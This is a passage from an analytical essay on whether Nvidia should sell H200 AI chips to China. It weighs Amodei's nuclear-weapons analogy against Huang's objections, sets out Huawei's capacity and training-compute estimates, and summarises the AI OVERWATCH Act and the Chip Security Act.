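Patel then made his own comparison, saying that AI was like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses but which America still does not want to send to other countries. According to Patel's transcript, Huang said, "It's a lousy analogy. It's an illogical analogy."

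NDTV's *'Lunacy'* joined these two answers into a single reply to Amodei, but Huang used only "lunacy" to describe the North Korea comparison, and used "lousy" and "illogical" to describe Patel's uranium comparison. The uranium comparison is much milder because it allows for peaceful uses, but Huang rejected it just as firmly.

Patel also changed who was boasting in Amodei's analogy, from the United States to Boeing. Huang was therefore replying to a harsher charge against companies like his than Amodei had made.

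Besides using the word "lunacy," Huang gave some arguments in the exchange. Patel asked why computing power was not a weapon if it could run a model that broke into American software. Huang said the solution was for American researchers to talk with China and other countries, so that people did not use the technology in that way. When Patel described Chinese companies reaching the next Mythos first, on Nvidia hardware, Huang said, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen."

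He therefore accepted that AI could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Although he scorned the comparison with nuclear weapons, his remedy was talks between rivals about what not to do with AI, which is how governments have tried to manage nuclear weapons.

Huang also argued that Patel's logic would apply equally to ordinary processors and memory chips. "You might as well say it to electricity," he said. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory. Huang replied that American companies sell a lot of memory and processors to China, and that he thought this was right. Both descriptions are accurate, since Washington allows sales of the ordinary products but restricts the technology behind the best ones. Whether a product is common therefore does not settle how to treat its most powerful versions.

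Huang made his most specific objection when Patel returned to uranium. "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves," he said. Patel asked why Chinese companies were then buying Nvidia's chips, and Huang said Nvidia's were better. Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself. Huang answered that buyers without a better choice take the only one they have. His position is consistent, but it implies that the sales would leave Chinese developers better equipped than they would be without them.

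Huang also said the controls made America give up a huge market "all for the benefit of one company". He did not name the company but almost certainly meant Anthropic, because earlier, while discussing models like Mythos, he had asked why Patel was so fixated on "that one company". This was a milder form of the old charge of self-interest. Yet in the same interview he called Anthropic "an extraordinary company", said its existence was "great for the world" and said he was "delighted to be an investor". He also regretted that Nvidia had not been able to invest years earlier, when Anthropic turned to Google and Amazon for money and used their chips in return.

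Huang had a lot of money at stake in this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, warned in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang was "doubtless talking his agenda and book" and had proved an unreliable narrator. That is a good reason to check Huang's figures on Chinese chip production, but it matters less for his objections to the analogy, which anyone can assess without trusting him.

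### "That analogy is stupid"

Huang returned to the subject in May as a guest speaker on Stanford's course CS 153, Frontier Systems. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* says he was asked about access to Nvidia's chips for "adversarial countries", but does not quote the question. It presents his answer as a response to Amodei. However, Huang does not mention Amodei, North Korea or China in the remarks it quotes, and other people were also using nuclear comparisons by then.

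Huang called the analogy between Nvidia GPUs and atomic bombs "stupid". He said that a billion people had Nvidia GPUs and that he advocated them "to my family, my kids, to people I love", but did not advocate atomic bombs to anybody. He thought that people who started from the analogy could not "finish the rest of the thoughts".

He had drawn this contrast before Davos. "Everybody needs AI. Nobody needs atomic bombs," he said on the investors' podcast BG2Pod, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) dates to 26 September 2025. He was explaining why every country should have its own AI.

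According to an automated summary of the Stanford lecture, Recall's *Jensen Huang from NVIDIA on the Compute Behind Intelligence* (2026), Huang also rejected the idea that AI would suddenly become immensely powerful and take over the world, and thought it irresponsible to present such science fiction as fact. This objection weakens Amodei's case more than the joke about family does, because his comparison depends on a forecast of extremely powerful AI.

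In June, Huang told Nvidia's shareholders that the company would put the country first if a sale conflicted with American national security, as The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reported. Amodei could agree with that principle, but he and Huang differ on whether selling the H200 to China would create such a conflict.

### What the nuclear comparison claims

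In his comparison, Amodei claims that the chips would give the buyer a decisive military capability, that the buyer is hostile, and that the seller is treating its revenue as a gain for the nation.

The claim about military capability had little direct evidence in January, though Mythos later provided some. An attacker could use a model that finds flaws in every major operating system, and more chips would let the attacker run more copies. But defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws first, and Anthropic wanted to give American companies time to do this. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, protect their owner only by threatening retaliation. Being good at breaking into software also falls far short of being able to win a war, so Mythos supports a weaker claim than Amodei's.

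Huang himself called China "an adversary" on the podcast. But the United States has almost no trade with North Korea and an enormous amount with China, which has had nuclear weapons for decades. Many of the likely H200 customers are commercial companies, and the January rule forbids sales for military use. Huang has said that the Chinese military would avoid American chips anyway, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware, however, cited public documents showing that Chinese universities with close ties to the country's military industry had acquired servers containing Nvidia's A100 chips. Most of the buyers are therefore not comparable to North Korea, but the computing power may not stay with them.

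The comparison is most accurate in its description of the seller. The US government collects money on each chip and presents the sales as a gain for American technology. Huang asked Patel to acknowledge that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial".

Besides revenue, Huang wants Chinese developers to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, so that AI models around the world run best on American hardware. Amodei's analogy to selling nuclear weapons leaves out this benefit, because a country that buys a bomb does not come to depend on the seller's programming tools. The analogy therefore can't show that the benefit is too small to justify the sales.

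### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear weapon has no ordinary civilian use, while the same AI chip can help develop drugs, analyse medical scans or run a customer-service chatbot. A ban on the H200 would therefore do some harm to Chinese hospitals and businesses, unlike a ban on selling warheads.

Huang exaggerated this point at Stanford, however. Amodei was talking about data-centre chips, whereas most of Huang's billion users have graphics cards in personal computers. The GPUs Huang recommends to his family are presumably not data-centre chips like the H200 either. Amodei's argument would not require taking away anyone's gaming card.

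The effect of a chip sale also depends on its size. One H200 would need 12,500 years to complete a training run that keeps 50,000 of them busy for three months (round numbers, for illustration), whereas a single warhead can destroy much of a city. One reader commented under the Tom's Hardware article that a GPU is not like an atomic bomb but "like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory", which would make 100,000 GPUs one factory. The figure is obviously not serious, but the comparison correctly ties the danger to the total number of chips.

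This difference affects policy. The January rule lets Nvidia export up to half as many H200s to China as it has shipped to American users. People can disagree about whether half is too many, but selling North Korea any number of nuclear warheads would be unacceptable. Amodei's comparison to nuclear weapons therefore made any limit above zero sound absurd without his having to argue against it.

Huang made a similar complaint to Patel, saying that Patel's argument went to "extremes", as if giving China any computing power would mean losing everything. Patel replied that he was not assuming a threshold, and that every additional chip helps to train a better model. He was right that harm can grow gradually. But if it does, a small sale does a small amount of harm, and the government has to weigh that harm against whatever the sale is worth.

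Huang's objection that other companies make chips is weaker than he suggested. North Korea makes its own nuclear weapons, but that is no reason to sell it more. A sale should be judged by how much it adds to what the buyer can already make or buy. For chips, that depends on how many Huawei can produce and how good they are, and Huang's objection carries little weight without those figures.

Finally, a buyer of chips still needs electricity, data and skilled engineers to train a model, and then has to adapt it for military use. A finished warhead needs far less further work. On the other hand, a developer that has trained a dangerous model can copy it with little effort and run the copies on other chips, while every additional warhead needs its own nuclear material. Stopping sales later would not remove a model already trained on the chips.

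### An analogy about stakes

Amodei's best defence is that he was comparing the stakes, so the things he compared need not work the same way. If a doctor compares heavy smoking to Russian roulette, the comparison is reasonable if the risk of death is similar, even though cigarettes and guns kill in different ways. A smoker who wants to refute it has to address that risk.

On this reading, the fact that people use GPUs for games does not answer Amodei's argument. If his forecast of a "country of geniuses" is correct, helping a rival government build one could matter as much as helping it get nuclear weapons, even though the chips are harmless on their own. Huang's claim that no such AI is about to appear suddenly does address the argument.

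This defence works, but it means the analogy expresses how dangerous Amodei thinks the sales are without giving any reason to believe him.

The analogy also makes the danger sound certain, because everyone knows what a nuclear warhead can do, while AI's abilities in a few years are a matter of opinion. Someone who gives Amodei's forecast a one-in-ten chance of being right has enough reason for serious caution about the chips, but would also have to consider the nine-in-ten chance that a ban would mainly cost American companies sales and encourage their Chinese competitors. That person might reasonably decide either way, so "crazy" is too strong a word for the choice. Huang was partly right that starting from the bomb makes it hard to finish the thought.

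Huang also objected to the effect of such talk on the public. He told Patel that it did the country a disservice to frighten people into thinking of AI as a nuclear bomb, or to scare them away from becoming programmers and radiologists. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* also covers his frustration with "doomers" and their influence in Washington. Frightening people without reason does harm, but Huang and Amodei disagree about whether there is a reason.

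### A dual-use comparison

A better comparison would be with a dual-use good (one with both civilian and military uses), such as Patel's enriched uranium. It is an ingredient, its danger depends on the quantity, and several countries can make it. It also comes in grades. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, and weapons usually need about 90%.

America has long supplied foreign power stations with low-enriched uranium under international inspection, so Patel was wrong to suggest that it does not want to send enriched uranium to other countries. Another reader of the Tom's Hardware article pointed out that the different grades of uranium made Atoms for Peace possible, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. The uranium comparison could therefore support selling weaker chips under supervision and keeping the strongest at home just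 as well as it could support a ban.

However, chips would be harder to supervise than reactor fuel. The fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is. An H200 can switch from running a medical model to running one that attacks computer networks without any alteration, and an inspector examining the chip afterwards cannot tell which it ran.

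A third reader suggested the Cray supercomputers of the 1970s and 1980s. The US government restricted their export too, saying a foreign government could use one to design nuclear weapons. This seems the closest match because a Cray was also a general-purpose machine for very large calculations, with many peaceful uses such as weather forecasting, and the government worried about what a particular buyer might calculate. The main difference is that a Cray could only help people design a weapon, while Amodei expects the model running on the chips to be the source of military power itself.

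Comparing the H200 to a Cray would have earned Amodei no headlines, but it would have shown more clearly that he and Huang disagree about which chips China should be allowed to buy. Huang told Patel that nobody was advocating shipping everything to China and that America should always have the best chips, have the most of them and get them first. So he accepts a limit but thinks the H200 falls within it. Amodei had wanted to ban even the much weaker H20.

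## Would selling the chips help China catch up?

Amodei thinks that American companies are years ahead of Chinese ones in making AI chips, that a shortage of chips is what most limits Chinese AI developers, and that advanced AI will decide which countries are powerful. He concludes that selling the H200 to China would give away the advantage that matters most.

Those claims alone don't show that selling the chips would help China catch up, because a sale helps Chinese developers only if they could not have made, smuggled or rented the same computing power. Huang also argues that refusing to sell has a drawback, because it leaves Huawei with a large market to itself.

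### How far behind Huawei is

The evidence for an American lead in chipmaking is strong. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300, an improved Blackwell chip, does nearly seven times as many as the Ascend. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026, 1.5 million compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100s that Nvidia's would equal.

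The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which wants to keep the export controls, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projected that they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. It also estimated that Huawei's total output would be 2% of Nvidia's for the rest of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*.

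Huawei's main problem is memory. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and China makes few of these stacks. Epoch AI thinks half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind instead. Another 430,000 chips use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. The remaining chips are about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with the fastest memory, and a quarter of those also depend on smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

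Huawei announced a faster schedule for its next chips in September 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's research, Somala and Bye (2026) still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia.

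The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is smaller for running models than for training them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does about three times as much work as Huawei's Ascend 950DT when running a model, and eight to ten times as much when training one. It also finds that the two chips use about the same energy per token.

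Other Chinese companies besides Huawei make AI chips. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025, and several smaller companies have delivered tens of thousands between them. But each company's chips use their own software and connections, so a developer cannot easily combine chips from different companies to train one large model.

The H200 is an old chip by American standards, but it is better for training than anything Huawei makes. It does about twice as many calculations per second as the Ascend 950DT, with nearly the same amount of memory and 20% more bandwidth. Chinese companies can make only weaker chips, and not very many of them, although Huang told Patel that they could make chips like the H200 themselves.

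### Is a shortage of chips the main obstacle?

Amodei's best evidence for this was the admission about the embargo by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 question-and-answer session with investors, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Cunningham thought that ratio was fair for running models but far too favorable to Huawei for training them. He estimated that the 16,000 chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 model. Demand through DeepSeek's paid services was roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. On those figures, DeepSeek could serve its paying customers on Huawei chips alone. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, still appear to use Nvidia hardware for their most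 important training runs.

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a very large model, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham found the claim technically plausible and estimated that the training run took about 33 days. The chips' small memory was the main bottleneck, so Meituan designed the model around that limit and divided the work among the chips in six different ways. LongCat 2.0 is competent but well below the best models, with benchmark scores near those of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

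Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with Amodei's argument because it came close to the best American models with an apparently small amount of computation. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it is divided into 896 parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. About 104 billion parameters are active for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a developer build a very large model that needs less computation at each step than if all its parameters were used.

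A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. For LongCat, with 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, that gives about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimated about 2.4 × 10²⁵ for K3. He assumed it was trained on as much text as LongCat, because Moonshot has not disclosed the amount. If Moonshot used twice as much, the number of operations is about twice as high.

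A sceptic of the controls can argue that chips matter less than Amodei supposes, because Moonshot got close to the leaders without a huge training run. Amodei's answer, from his 2025 essay on DeepSeek, is that developers put whatever they save into building a better model. With ten times the computing power, Moonshot could have used the same design for a stronger K3, or tried many more designs before choosing one. Chinese developers have made up for part of the shortage through better engineering, but engineers at American companies can use the same methods and have more chips.

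The shortage therefore seriously limits training in China, and limits running models to a lesser degree. It is less certain whether the shortage is the main limit. Chinese chips also have worse software than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese software as bug-prone and poorly documented. This is another reason to want American chips, and it means that a larger supply of Huawei's chips would not solve the whole problem.

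### When AI will matter

Huang agrees that AI matters to national power. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "America must win the global AI competition," and *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) calls this imperative for national security. Similarly, *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company assumes AI may be humanity's last technological revolution. All of these men sell AI or the chips for it, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

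Amodei and Huang differ more about timing. If such powerful models arrive as soon as Amodei forecasts, the health of Huawei's business in 2035 hardly matters. If they are twenty years away, it matters which country has the better chip industry by then, and Huang's worry about strengthening Huawei becomes the more important one.

### What 100,000 H200s could do

Suppose a Chinese developer bought 100,000 H200s and used them all to train one model. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that the developer gets 40% of that speed, for 90 days:

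100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The total could be up to twice as high if the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does. The table compares the total with Cunningham's estimates for the two Chinese models and with the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. The last row is calculated from his estimate that 50,000 GB300s could train K3 in about five days.

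| Training run | Operations | Size of the H200 run in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 31 times as large |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 13 times as large |
| US reporting threshold (2023) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3 times as large |
| 100,000 GB300s for 90 days | About 8.6 × 10²⁶ | About a third as large |

The H200s would thus allow a training run far larger than the one behind China's best-known recent model. They would not match an American cluster with the same number of newer chips. Leading American developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, but Anthropic's 2025 filing cited an increase of about fivefold a year. At that pace, a company that started 2025 with a run of 10²⁶ operations would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ two years later, eight times the H200 run.

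A developer also needs computing power before the final run, to test designs and train smaller versions. Cunningham thinks the final run may take a fifth or less of the total. If so, a project like K3 needs at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in all, and 100,000 H200s could complete up to ten such projects in a year. That capacity may be worth more to a Chinese developer than one enormous run, because the developer would no longer have to ration its experiments.

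Matching the H200s with Chinese chips would be hard. Cunningham estimates that 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could train K3 in 90 days, so a run 13 times as large would need about 350,000 of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 in 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates the H200's advantage, because Cunningham's figure accounts for time lost to breakdowns and the 40% above does not. Developers could also use Huawei's other chips for some of the training. Even so, 100,000 H200s would be a large addition to the chips Chinese developers could otherwise train on.

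The January rule could allow more than that, because it ties Nvidia's exports to its American sales. If the cap came to 500,000 H200s, those chips would have more than half the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

The example favors Amodei's argument in one respect, because it assumes that one developer gets every chip. Real sales would go to several companies, and some of those would use the chips to run shopping or search services. A single developer could afford the chips, though. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would cost $2.5 billion, and Moonshot's latest funding round alone raised $3.5 billion.

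### Smuggling, renting and distillation

If Chinese developers can get American computing power anyway, a ban on legal sales achieves less. Amodei estimated in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The data-centre company Megaspeed, which Congress is now investigating, may test that estimate. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to media reports cited in Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. At $25,000 each, $2 billion would buy 80,000 chips. Investigators have not established that any of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

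Huang has become less sure of himself about chip smuggling. He used to claim to be certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). In June 2026 he told shareholders that data centres built on smuggled chips were unworkable, The Next Web reported. By December he was telling senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has announced that its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, will cover more than 100,000 chips already in use, which is less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

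A Chinese company can avoid smuggling by renting Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and training its model there. Those chips may well be Blackwells, which Nvidia cannot sell to China, and a company with enough of them would gain little from buying H200s. But a government can order a cloud provider to drop a customer, while a chip sold to China keeps working until it breaks. Someone could reasonably oppose the sales and tolerate the rentals for that reason, though Anthropic wants limits on both.

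Distillation needs fewer chips. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The new model can gain abilities that the original developer found through long and expensive experiments. Chip controls don't prevent this, because it only requires access to the stronger model.

Distillation still requires chips. A developer needs them to build a model capable enough to train this way, and needs more to serve customers afterwards. A model that learns by imitation is also more likely to follow the leader closely than to overtake it. Distillation could therefore keep Chinese developers within a few months of the leader despite the controls, but it gives them no obvious way to get ahead.

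Distillation also makes estimates like the one for K3 harder to interpret. If a developer has distilled an American model, the total excludes the computation that went into that model, so the new model appears to have needed less computation than it did. K3's performance alone is not enough to determine whether Moonshot did this.

Smuggling, rented access and distillation all help Chinese developers, which weakens Amodei's argument but does not defeat it. Smuggling is risky, rented access can end, and distillation does not supply computing power, so a company that already relies on all three would still want 100,000 H200s of its own.

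### Huang's case for selling

Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reported that Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November 2026. On 1 December he defended the China sales in prepared remarks to two House committees. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G." He argued that shutting out American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market where it could grow, improve its technology and set its own standards.

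American leadership in chips does not appear to depend on revenue from China, though the sum is large for shareholders. In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry". Losing sales on that scale could in principle leave an American chipmaker with less to spend on its next products, but Nvidia shows no sign of this. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure for a year earlier. If the $50 billion is an annual figure, the whole Chinese market would have added only about 12% to that quarter's data-centre revenue.

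Huang has more evidence on his side about Huawei's home market. Huawei's Eric Xu says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though he was relying on the company's own data. In June, Deng (2026) expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate chip sales for Chinese AI servers (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Some analysts think domestic chips will supply 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

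Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that US export controls are pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so creating the rival the United States fears. He thinks AI developers who want protection from competition have encouraged the policy.

But Mueller also says that the Chinese government discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips and that it set up a $47 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024. Beijing was itself protecting Huawei's market, and the United States cannot open that market by allowing sales when the Chinese government wants to keep it closed.

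More customers would not help Huawei much in the short run either, because a shortage of fast memory limits how many chips it can make. If Chinese companies bought 100,000 H200s, Huawei could probably still sell every chip it made. Huang's argument would become stronger later in the decade, when Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to have grown and Huawei's sales to depend more on the quality of its chips.

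Huang told the senators that his first principle is that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Nvidia owes much of its position to CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. Developers who have written CUDA code for years are reluctant to switch. If Chinese engineers have to use Huawei's software instead, they will find its faults and help fix them. Other countries may then adopt it, along with the free models Chinese companies release.

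This is the best part of Huang's case, and there are signs that it is happening. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Guo Ping wants any large model to run efficiently on Huawei's hardware. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. The controls have forced Chinese engineers to do work they might otherwise have put off for years.

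For now, Huawei has few chips to export. It makes less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and Chinese buyers want most of those chips. Keeping developers on CUDA may also matter less over time. Guo told the new employees that rapid progress in AI could weaken advantages like CUDA, presumably because AI models can do more of the tedious work of rewriting code for another chip. If he is right, selling H200s would do less to keep developers on CUDA than Huang hopes.

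Huang fears that Huawei will repeat in AI its success in 5G, where it became a leading supplier worldwide and no American company offered a full alternative. But Huawei could make competitive 5G equipment cheaply and in large quantities, while its AI chips are scarce and about four years behind. Anthropic's Chhabra had drawn the opposite lesson from 5G, that China buys foreign technology only until it can replace it.

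Chhabra's version fits better with what the Chinese government has done since, which is to let in few American chips while building up its own industry. But the two lessons are compatible, since China may use foreign chips to catch up when it has them and build its own industry faster when it does not. The United States then has to choose between selling chips, which helps Chinese AI developers now, and refusing, which helps Chinese chipmakers later. Huang rarely acknowledges the first effect, and Amodei rarely acknowledges the second.

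### What Nvidia sold in 2026

Nvidia disclosed in February 2026 that it had received a licence to export H200s, and in March Huang told Axios that the company's licences covered customers in China. On 14 May, while Trump was visiting China, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the chip. Curi and Caputo, who describe these events, could not tell how many sales followed, because the Chinese government had halted some purchases that the US government had approved.

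Nvidia did ship some H200s to customers based in China, but it said on its August earnings call that these shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. It told investors in its quarterly report that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling everything its licences allowed. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year.

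Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so 1% of its data-centre revenue was less than $962 million. At $25,000 a chip, that is fewer than about 38,500 H200s. The true number could be far lower, since "less than 1%" could also mean a tenth of 1%, or under 4,000 chips.

A tiny share of Nvidia's business could still matter to a Chinese developer. If one company had all 38,500 chips and ran them for 90 days, as in the earlier example, it could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the estimate for K3's training run. If ten buyers split the chips equally, each could do about half as many operations as the K3 estimate in that time. If the total were only 4,000 chips, the lower figure, they would make almost no difference to Chinese AI as a whole.

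Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

The sales were too small to test Amodei's prediction well. A Commerce Department official indicated in late February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, and any that arrived later almost certainly came too late to contribute much to K3, which appeared in July. K3 therefore does not show that the sales helped China catch up. A lack of Chinese progress in late 2026 would not have shown that the sales were harmless either, because most of the chips Amodei worried about never arrived.

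Huang's prediction hasn't been properly tested either, because Chinese developers never got enough H200s to replace Huawei's chips with them. But one assumption behind it now looks doubtful. Huang spoke as if American rules were keeping Nvidia out of a $50 billion market, but when Washington relaxed them, Beijing kept most of the market closed.

Beijing's restrictions lend some support to Huang's view that American chips threaten Huawei's growth, since a government that was not worried about this would have less reason to turn them away. The restrictions also suggest that Chinese officials were less desperate for the H200 than Amodei's argument implies, or thought their developers could get enough computing power in other ways. But while the American licences remain available, Beijing can change its mind and allow H200 purchases when Chinese developers need them most, then stop them when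 Huawei can replace the chips.

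## The 2026 fight in Congress over chip sales

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, the day after Amodei's remarks in Davos. The bill was already before the committee when he spoke, so he can take little credit for the vote. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, sponsored the bill. The committee counted 15 cosponsors and listed supporters including American Compass, a conservative think tank, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also defended the GAIN AI Act.

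Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, introduced a Senate version on 30 April. Two Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, joined him.

### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) requires a licence to sell "covered" data-centre chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to any company with its headquarters or a parent company in one of those countries, wherever it operates. The Commerce Department must notify Congress before granting a licence, and must refuse every application to sell "restricted" chips, which are the most powerful covered chips.

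The bill uses the same performance score as the January rule. The table applies the Senate text to the chips discussed so far and to a hypothetical new chip.

| Chip | Score | Treatment under the Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,400 | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
| New chip half as powerful as the H200 | About 7,900 | Always refused |
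| Blackwell B200 | 36,000 | Always refused |

The H20 falls just short of the bill's limits on calculating power, but its fast memory makes it a covered chip anyway. The threshold for restricted chips is a score of 21,000, the same as the ceiling in the January rule. For chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, the threshold is 4,800, so the department would have to refuse the imaginary chip but could still license the stronger H200. The lower threshold would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China that scores just under 21,000, though it could still seek a licence for a new chip as weak as the H20.

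Before approving a covered chip, the Commerce Department would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed licence and written assurances at least 30 days in advance, or 60 days in summer, when Congress is often away. Officials would have to certify, for example, that the buyer had never supported the Chinese military, intelligence services or surveillance, even indirectly, and never would. They would find it hard to certify this for any large Chinese technology company. Khawam pointed out that the Defense Department already lists Tencent, a likely customer, as a Chinese military company.

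Officials would also have to certify that the sale did not harm America's lead over China in total installed computing power. A strict reading would rule out almost any sale, since every chip sold to China narrows the lead a little. An administration that favoured the sales would presumably read the requirement more loosely.

Under the House version, Congress could use the 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. If the president vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. The process is modeled on the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed American weapons sales since 1976. Khawam reported that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that act, and that none has blocked a sale.

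Congress has more influence over arms sales than this record suggests, because the State Department shows committees its plans before giving formal notice and generally waits if a committee leader objects. Khawam doubted that the same custom would develop for chips, since the bill's purpose is to restrain an administration that disagrees with it. Without that custom, the main drawback for the White House of approving an H200 licence would be publicity.

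The bill treats the H200 much like a fighter jet, which the government may sell after review, but prohibits any sale of Blackwell chips to these countries. Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons implies that neither chip should be sold to them.

The Senate version would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The administration would have to examine whether China would cut its own chip production if it could buy American chips, which is close to what Huang argues. It would also have to estimate how capable Chinese AI would be with only Chinese-made chips, which would help test Amodei's argument. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could shorten the freeze by writing it quickly.

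The bill would benefit American cloud companies. Those the Commerce Department designated as "trusted" could move chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence, if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and met security standards. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all rent computing power to Anthropic, would be obvious candidates.

Some opponents say the bill attacks the president's authority over foreign affairs, an objection that Trump's adviser David Sacks had endorsed in January. Khawam thought this objection weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade and the president controls exports under laws that Congress passed. Congress also set a close precedent in the defence law for 1999, which moved commercial satellites to a stricter export regime because Congress was worried about technology reaching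 China.

Khawam had more sympathy for the objection that a flat ban on the best chips could outlast the reasons for it. He would have preferred notice and review for those chips too. Critics on the other side think review is too weak even for the H200, because a president who wants a sale can nearly always get it.

### How the Chip Security Act would work

The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with chips that the government knows are going to China. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Republican Congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to address chips that are legally exported to other countries and then end up in China.

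A text of the bill from the House China Select Committee gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way to confirm their location before they can be exported. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, would give companies more choice in how to comply: regular inspections at the customer's site, certificates from an American operator that controls the chips, or "ping-based" location checks.

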